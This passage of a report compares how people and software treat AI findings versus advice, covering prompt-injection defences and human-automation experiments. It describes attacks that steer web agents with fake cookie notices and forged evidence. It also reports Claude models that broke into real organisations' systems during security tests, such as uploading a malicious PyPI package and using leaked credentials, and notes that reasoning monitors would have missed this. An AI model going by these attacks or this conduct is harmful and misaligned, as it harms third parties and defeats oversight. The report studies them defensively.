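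CaMeL's labels can also stop the payment, because a policy can refuse any account number that came from an email. But when a supplier really does change banks, the new number gets the same label as the thief's, so someone has to approve the change. If an employee enters the thief's number in the supplier file by mistake, that can defeat both protections, because the number becomes one of the 200 options and later payments will read it from a source the policy trusts. For the label to remain useful, the file would have to record that the number came from an email and whether anyone had confirmed it.

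If an agent's plan has branches, a false fact can also determine which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. For example, plans for using a website usually include a step for closing the cookie notice. An attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the model that looks at the screen reports the fake notice's position. The agent then follows its plan exactly, clicks on the notice and arrives at the attacker's website. A plan with ten yes-or-no checks in a row may have up to 1,024 paths, so an attacker who controls the answers can choose among many, even though each answer carries only one bit. Adding branches makes the agent more useful but also gives attackers more ways to steer it.

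The usual remedy for false facts is to compare sources. Foerster and colleagues considered checking what the model reports seeing against the page's underlying code, and asking an independent model to confirm it. They also built an attack against each check. One put the fake notice into the code itself, and the other altered an advertisement's pixels so that the model's report looked plausible. The researchers assumed that the attacker could roughly predict the agent's plan. Such checks reduce the risk but can't rule it out, whereas a fixed plan does rule out new actions.

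Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent has a simple protection of this sort, although they designed it to guard against hidden instructions. It scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product, and takes the median, or middle, score. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If a competitor replaces one of the 9s with a 0, the median is still 8, while the average falls from 8.2 to 6.4. To lower the median below 7, they would have to control three of the five reviews. This works for products because many people review them independently, but it wouldn't work for an invoice, which is a single source.

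### When the instructions themselves were false

All these defences assume that the user's or operator's own prompt is reliable. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Each prompt included an instruction to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and a statement that the model had no internet access. This was false, because a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. The statement came from the people entitled to give the model its task, not from an attacker, so a defence based on the origin of text would have accepted it.

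In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

The obvious explanation is that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic said as much in July. But after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Some of the evidence came from showing Mythos 5 parts of its own record again, or restarting it from an earlier point with the record altered:

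- When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly recognised such signs after only about 1% of its actions.
- Just before it committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of reruns in which it said that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, as before.
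- A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the planned upload every time, though in 22% of reruns the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
- A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

The false description contributed to the upload, since an unmistakable correction stopped it. But the model continued even when it had good reason to doubt the description, so a small correction to its beliefs would not have stopped it. These reruns are imperfect evidence because another model simulated some of the replies, the record already contained misconduct, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results.

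The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. It was much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. A false statement about the connection can't explain a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

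Ranking text by authority offers little protection against a mistake like the one in these prompts. A user or operator may be entitled to decide what an agent should do and still be wrong about what the agent is connected to. The better evidence was in the tool results, which a system like CaMeL treats as untrusted. An agent therefore needs one ranking for whose instructions to follow and another for whose factual claims to believe. A direct test of the connection should count for more than a sentence in the prompt when the agent judges whether a network is real. The agent would still have to keep to its existing permissions whatever the test showed, because an attacker could forge a result to widen them.

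The false description also affected a safeguard. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Other monitors, which can block a model while it works, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, a safeguard that would have worked whether or not the models judged their surroundings correctly.

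## Experiments on people who receive findings or advice

Defences against prompt injection separate descriptions from commands inside software. Many organisations also have a person decide whether to act on the AI's output, and expect that person to notice when it is wrong. If people examine findings more critically than advice, an organisation could reduce harm just by having its AI report findings without giving advice. Researchers have tested this since 1990, first with pilots and control-room operators and more recently with people who use language models.

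Such an experiment needs to measure both how much people gain when the AI's output is right and how much they lose when it is wrong. Someone who ignores the AI avoids its errors but also misses its benefits, so a format that merely makes people more likely to ignore it isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do for a person into four stages, and many later experiments use this scheme.

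| Stage | Example in a hospital | Closest kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | A monitor draws attention to abnormal symptoms | Extraction |
| Information analysis | A program combines the symptoms into a diagnosis | Description |
| Action selection | A program proposes a treatment | Recommendation |
| Action implementation | A pump delivers the drug | Action |

The match is only approximate at the first stage, because a machine that draws attention to some symptoms leaves others out. A machine can also do more or less of the work within a stage. At the third stage, for example, it may list several treatments, propose a single one, or go ahead with that one unless somebody objects. Researchers say the *degree of automation* is higher when a machine covers later stages or does more within one.

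A higher degree of automation is expected to improve results while the machine works and worsen them when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). The average agreement was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down. People also tended to be less aware of what was going on when the machine did more (−0.29).

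Six of the experiments compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected an action. In these six, the averages were 0.68 and −0.90, a much sharper trade-off. The researchers concluded that there is a critical boundary between analysing information and selecting an action, and they recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever they might have to take over.

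That boundary is close to the one between descriptions and recommendations, but the evidence for it is weaker than a figure of −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the rankings record whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were. A breakdown also meant that the machine stopped helping altogether and people had to do the job by hand. An accounts department will fall behind if its invoice agent stops working for a day, but an agent that keeps working and reports a thief's account number is a greater danger.

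### Wrong diagnoses and wrong instructions

In other experiments, the machine kept working but gave a wrong answer. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and nine had a display that also showed what to do about it. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), both displays considerably increased correct responses when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with none, mainly because they followed the display even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it. Errors hurt performance more when the display included instructions. In 2007 Rovira and others found a similar pattern in command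 and control decisions, where wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid named a single best option.

Manzey and colleagues' own experiment didn't show this difference. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves could leak, jam or stick open. The students had to identify each fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked unaided, and the other 42 were split equally into three groups, each with a different aid. Every aid gave a series of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

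| What the aid provided | Average time to identify a fault | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| A diagnosis and a list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| A diagnosis and a plan, which it carried out once the student confirmed | 20.9 seconds | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

Only one of the 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. The aids therefore did harm when they were wrong, even if they gave only a diagnosis. The best and worst results among the three aids were only two students apart, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

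The pilots' results may also have differed because their task was different. A student who accepted the diagnosis only had to pick the matching repair from a menu, so even the simplest aid almost dictated the next step. Pilots who learned where the ice was still had to work out a response, which perhaps gave them another chance to notice that something was wrong. If so, withholding advice protects people only when they still have to think about how to act on the finding. Someone in an accounts department who is told "the supplier's account number is X" has very little left to think about before acting.

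The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail and that they should check its diagnoses, and most did. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and apparently didn't notice that the readings contradicted the diagnosis. A promotion rule that requires a clerk to open the supplier file before approving a payment could fail in the same way, even though its records would show that the clerk had complied.

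When the students later had to work without an aid, those who had used the first two kinds controlled the system better than at the start, presumably because they had practised. Only the group whose aid carried out the repairs got slightly worse. In this experiment, one of the two behind the figure of −0.90, the boundary fell between selecting an action and carrying it out, one stage later than in the meta-analysis.

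### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students, who may not behave like professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed operating procedures either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness of the situation rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure didn't appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

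Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant. The computer support kept working, and support that works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
- The test of awareness asked crews which readings were important. A crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
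- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect on failures.
- It didn't measure routine performance, which is half of the predicted trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The first objection matters most for rules about AI outputs. Because the support system made no errors, the experiment couldn't test how experts handle wrong advice or wrong findings, such as a false diagnosis. It is still a good reason not to assume that automation dulls experts in general. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect extends to real workplaces.

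### The same output worded as advice or as a flag

In the aviation and life-support experiments, the advice added information to the diagnosis. A fairer test of the sceptics' claim that rewording an output changes nothing would keep the information the same. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) came close to this. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts responded to eight fictitious calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

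Some participants decided without AI. The others saw output from one of two versions of the language model GPT-2. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike. Half of the outputs were worded as prescriptions ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and half as descriptions ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Given the instructions, anyone could have inferred from the flag the same action that the advice recommended.

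The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two situations. Suppose someone calls the police in 30% of cases when the AI doesn't suggest it. An odds ratio of 2.82 means the AI's suggestion raises this to about 55%. A ratio of 1.57 means it rises to about 40%, and a ratio of 1 means no change. The table gives the effect of a suggestion to call the police, with 95% confidence intervals.

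| | Worded as advice | Worded as a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

Participants without AI showed no measurable bias. With advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. With flags from the same model, all four ratios were between 0.79 and 1.12, and none differed measurably from 1.

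Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately and didn't report a test of the difference between advice and flags. Such a test is necessary, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when the two barely differ. The published intervals allow a rough one:

z = (ln OR₁ − ln OR₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here OR₁ and OR₂ are the two odds ratios, ln is the natural logarithm, and each standard error (SE) is the width of the interval on the log scale divided by 3.92. Chance alone seldom produces a z above 2. For the influence of the biased model, z is about 3.8 among clinicians and 5.2 among non-experts, so people clearly followed its advice more than its flags. The evidence that flags also reduced bias is good for Muslim men (z of 2.2 and 3.0) but weaker for African-American men (z of 1.2 and 1.8).

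Flags from the unbiased model also had less influence than its advice. Among non-experts, its flags had no measurable effect, while its advice nearly tripled the odds. Clinicians did respond to its flags, though apparently less than to its advice (z is about 1.8). Flags therefore protected people from bad output partly because people paid less attention to flags in general, including good ones. Adam and colleagues suggest, only as a possible explanation, that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because that model suggested calling the police unreasonably often, which would be real discernment. The experiment also had no correct answers to score decisions against, so it can't show how much useful help people lost.

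The two formats differed in more than their wording. When the model favoured medical help, the prescriptive version recommended it, but the descriptive version showed no flag. People can easily overlook a missing flag, which may explain some of the difference in how they responded. Still, the experiment counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' argument, because people treated the flag and the advice differently even though both pointed to the same action.

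A later experiment supports the finding about advice. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates, some with simulated AI recommendations. Participants who had no recommendations or neutral ones picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. The experiment didn't test findings without advice, so it can't show whether an AI description of each candidate would have done less harm.

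### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also withhold its conclusion and show only the material behind it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini model had given to users. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average unaided person.

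The AI got 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident right, while the majority vote of several people got 71.3%. Using the people's vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone.

The researchers then varied what people saw from the AI on the difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, of about 72 people each, received nothing or some combination of search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and the AI's confidence. Three of the groups show the main result. (The last figure in the table follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

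| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused over-reliance when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference either way, and neither did a debate format with one argument for each verdict. Paying people extra for accuracy didn't eliminate over-reliance on the full output.

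This study bears only indirectly on the choice between findings and advice because, in this report's terms, it compared two kinds of description. "This sentence is inaccurate" is a verdict on a fact and doesn't recommend an action, while the quotations are extractions. A program had confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word on the web page, a check that works for extractions but not for verdicts. In this task, though, the verdict was also the answer people had to enter, so they could accept it without further thought. The students who received only a diagnosis were in much the same position.

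The result for evidence is also slightly too favorable, because Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its verdict was wrong, even if it had found good evidence. Some people in the second group may have read sound quotations from which the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion, so the experiment doesn't show that people can cope with false or badly chosen evidence.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. By a later round, the average unaided person's accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer helped measurably, and the full output with verdicts and confidence reduced the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the votes of people who had seen the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than with unaided people, but practice may explain some of that difference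 because many of those who saw the evidence may have taken part in earlier rounds. An organisation that tests a display on new staff should test it again a year later.

### Evidence and explanations in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 complicate the idea that verdicts and reasoning cause over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people each assess eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw an AI's verdict and level of certainty, and could open two source documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

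Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed these rates. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. In earlier experiments where the evidence was behind links, few people opened it, but here 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. People apparently consult evidence more often when it is next to the verdict, much as the position of a review summary affects its influence.

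Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. Reading less may be how explanations lead to over-reliance, although people given explanations in this experiment didn't accept more wrong verdicts. Because everyone saw a verdict, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better with the documents alone. Participants could also opt for more research without having to do it, which probably made caution easier than it would be in a busy office.

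Explanations clearly helped in one of the experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law school admission test. An AI answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The 20 people who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones, and answered correctly 27.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. For the 20 who also saw a language model's explanation, the figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. That group's overall accuracy was 72.5%, better than the AI's 60%.

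Explanations therefore increased the benefit and reduced the harm, whereas in Jain and colleagues' study reasoning and verdicts together had increased both. This may be because readers can judge a logical argument from the text alone, so a bad explanation can help them spot a bad answer. But an explanation of a factual verdict summarises sources, and readers who don't open them have to trust the summary.

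Cohen and colleagues found no such advantage when they gave 100 people visual puzzles. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. It didn't differ significantly between people who saw only the AI's answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or probabilities. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. An explanation then made people more confident but no more accurate. These results show that one format won't suit every task, but the two larger experiments had 20 people in each group, too few to establish which format is best for a given task.

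### When a verdict is worth showing

The experiments show that people usually benefit from an AI's conclusion when it is right and often follow it when it is wrong, whether the conclusion is a diagnosis or an instruction. Adding advice to a finding made errors more harmful for the pilots and in the command decisions, but made no measurable difference among the engineering students. Wording an output as a flag reduced its influence, even when the model was unbiased. Only evidence without a conclusion both helped when the AI was right and caused no measurable harm when it was wrong, but that result comes from one task and people new to it.

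Whether the extra benefit of a verdict is worth the extra harm depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *r* of cases, people's overall accuracy with a given display is

accuracy = r · a_right + (1 − r) · a_wrong

where a_right and a_wrong are their accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong. With the figures from the fact-checking study, evidence alone gives 0.793*r* + 0.64(1 − *r*), and the full output gives about 0.86*r* + 0.45(1 − *r*). The two are equal when *r* is about 0.74. Below that, people do better with evidence alone, and above it they do better with the verdict as well.

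But once *r* passes about 0.76, the AI alone is more accurate than people with either display. On these figures, showing people the verdict is the most accurate option only in a very narrow range. The calculation is rough because it applies figures from the AI's least confident answers to other cases, and people may react differently to an AI that is rarely wrong. It is consistent with the results on the full set of sentences, where people with AI help did better than people without it but worse than the AI alone.

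Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose that a mistake made when the AI is wrong does nine times as much harm as one made when it is right, as it might if the first means paying a thief and the second means delaying a genuine invoice. The AI would then have to be right about 96% of the time, rather than 74%, before the full output became better than evidence alone. An organisation may also want a person to decide even when the AI is more accurate, because some decisions ought to express that person's own values.

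On these figures, dividing factual checks into two groups works better than using one display for all of them. A department could accept the AI's finding where its confidence has proved reliable, and give staff only the evidence for the rest. This requires an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. The gain would probably be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose their confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on recommendations, in which one group would see only the findings, another would also see the advice, and every case would have a known right answer.

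## Existing rules in aviation, medicine, credit and EU law

Regulators have had to write rules without the results of such an experiment. Some treat findings and advice differently, while others consider who relies on an output or how much harm an error would do. Aviation separates findings from advice most sharply, because the same machine gives pilots both within seconds.

### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

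Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any will come too close. If one might, it issues a *traffic advisory*, in which a voice says "traffic, traffic" and a display shows roughly where the other aircraft is. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) classes the display as an assessment of the situation and the order to climb as a decision, which in this report's terms are a description and a recommendation.

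A pilot who receives a traffic advisory must look for the other aircraft and get ready, but must not manoeuvre because of the advisory alone. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory must follow it at once, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In 2002 the international rules were unclear about what pilots should do when a resolution advisory conflicted with a controller's instruction.

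On the night of 1 July that year, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, working alone while his colleague rested, noticed too late that the two aircraft would cross paths. The German accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The table also draws on the aviation journalist Learmount for the Tupolev's side.

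| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS says "climb", but the crew keeps descending | TCAS says "descend", and the crew obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew tells the controller about its descent |
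| 21:35:24 | TCAS says "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the BFU's transcript, one of the Tupolev's crew remarks that "it says 'climb'", and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The controller also misdescribed the other aircraft's position, telling them it was to their right when it was to their left. His instruction to descend might have prevented a collision if the Boeing had stayed level, though it came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. Neither the controller nor the Tupolev's crew knew in time that the Boeing was descending too.

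The BFU listed the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as immediate causes. It also blamed the TCAS rules, which it called "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) notes that American rules already put TCAS ahead of the controller. It also describes a near-collision in almost the same circumstances over Japan 17 months earlier, between two airliners carrying 677 people.

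In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation rules, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

In aviation, pilots are therefore supposed to question the recommendation less than the description. One reason is that they have little time. At Überlingen, the crews had 36 seconds between the resolution advisory and the collision. Another is that each crew's advice works only if the other crew follows its own, so a pilot who first checked the advice against the view from the cockpit would make the other crew's advice less reliable. According to the BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's philosophy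 allows only one procedure after an advisory, which is to follow it.

The checking happens earlier, when engineers test the equipment and authorities approve it. After the accident, engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when one crew does the opposite of what it was told. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the recommended manoeuvre itself.

The rule for TCAS can depend on the form of the output because TCAS has a small, fixed vocabulary, so nobody can reword "climb" as "an experienced pilot would climb". The rule dealt with only one of the causes of the Überlingen collision. The BFU also found that the air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night.

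### Why the FDA regulates some findings more strictly than advice

In the United States, software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is normally a medical *device*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), software companies feared that the FDA was starting a broad programme to regulate medical software, and pressed Congress for clarification. Congress responded in 2016 by exempting five categories. One is *clinical decision support*, which is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

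1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
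4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to be the main thing she relies on.

The FDA explains how it reads these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and the criteria themselves haven't changed since 2016.

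Because of the first criterion, the FDA can regulate software that describes a patient's condition while exempting software that recommends what to do about it. Software that measures a nodule on a scan is a device even if it reports only the nodule's size. Software that reads the radiologist's written report and lists possible next steps can be exempt.

This is partly because the FDA had regulated image and signal analysis for many years, and Congress left that in place. Doctors can also check many recommendations more easily than measurements. If software recommends a drug because the patient meets three conditions in a published guideline, a doctor can read the guideline and look at the patient's record. She has no similar way to check a potassium level that software has calculated from an electrical signal. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026),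 by the law firm Hall Render, reports that the FDA has raised this problem for measurement, signal-processing and laboratory-test functions.

This explanation fits images less well, because a radiologist can look at the scan herself. The first criterion still applies in that case, so it is only a rough test of whether anyone can check the output.

A further reason, though the FDA doesn't state it, is that measurement comes before advice. Results from marketed devices used according to their labels generally count as medical information under the second criterion, so an exempt program can base its advice on measurements from regulated devices. Similarly, an accounts department confirms an account number with the supplier before a manager considers whether to pay.

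The boundary between a signal and medical information is sometimes unclear. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is information, while readings from a continuous monitor form a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between them. A doctor's note that an electrocardiogram shows an abnormal rhythm is also information, although the electrocardiogram itself is a signal.

### One answer or several

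The third criterion uses the plural "recommendations". In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took this to require a list of options, so software that gave a single specific answer failed the criterion. Developers objected because they seemed to need to offer several options even when only one was clinically appropriate, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

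In 2026, the FDA kept its reading of the law but said it would not enforce the device requirements in such cases if the software met the other criteria. Lawyers call this *enforcement discretion*. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could change its policy without Congress. Covington notes that the FDA didn't explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate.

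The FDA's examples show how small changes can move software back under regulation. FDA staff explained at a public meeting in March which criteria the examples fail. The meeting is recorded in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

| Software the FDA will leave alone | Similar software it regulates | Criterion that makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | 4 |
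| Turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings | 1 |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |

All the software in the left-hand column gives a single answer, so it fails the third criterion and depends on the FDA's enforcement discretion. A program that reports a 12% risk is therefore a device, even though it recommends nothing, and the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it. A program that lists three treatments in order of priority can be fully exempt.

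The FDA is concerned here with how much judgement the output leaves to the clinician. A list requires her to choose, but she can adopt a single answer without further thought, as people did with verdicts in the fact-checking experiment. A ranked list offers limited protection, though, if she always picks the first item.

### Time to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also show relevant patient facts and which expected data are missing. The 2026 revision adds that makers should present the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader.

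None of this helps a clinician who has no time to read it, so the FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion. It also cites *automation bias*, people's tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. An alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore remains a regulated device. Covington points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", but FDA staff said at the March meeting that a prediction about the next 24 hours doesn't automatically fail the criterion.

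In medicine, as in aviation, the checking happens earlier when the recipient can't do it. But a doctor may ignore a sepsis alarm, whereas pilots must follow TCAS.

Software that advises patients or their carers can't use this exemption, because the third criterion covers only professionals. A program that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take is therefore a device. Language models can qualify if they let a professional review the basis for their advice, but the FDA hasn't explained how a medical chatbot would do so. Meeting this requirement may be difficult, since a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it arrived at its answer.

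The criterion also depends on what the developer intends. The FDA says developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but it doesn't specify the tests. A program could meet the criterion even if busy doctors rarely opened the explanation.

### A scale instead of a boundary

The FDA may be moving away from fixed categories for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that proposes assessing risk on two scales. The first runs from providing information, through directing action, to taking action with or without supervision. The second measures how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output.

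The paper treats directing as a matter of degree. As Hall Render reports, an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or focused on action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive, so a developer couldn't escape scrutiny by rewording advice. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift towards instructions.

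*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes how the FDA ranks some examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the scale of harm, while telling someone whether chest pain requires a trip to hospital is high. A system that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because their consequences differ.

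The proposal has large gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't say which functions would count as devices or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the proposal leaves the existing exemption unchanged and doesn't match it exactly. The FDA took comments until 19 October and described its discussion paper as an early step, not draft guidance.

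### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from making decisions about people based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

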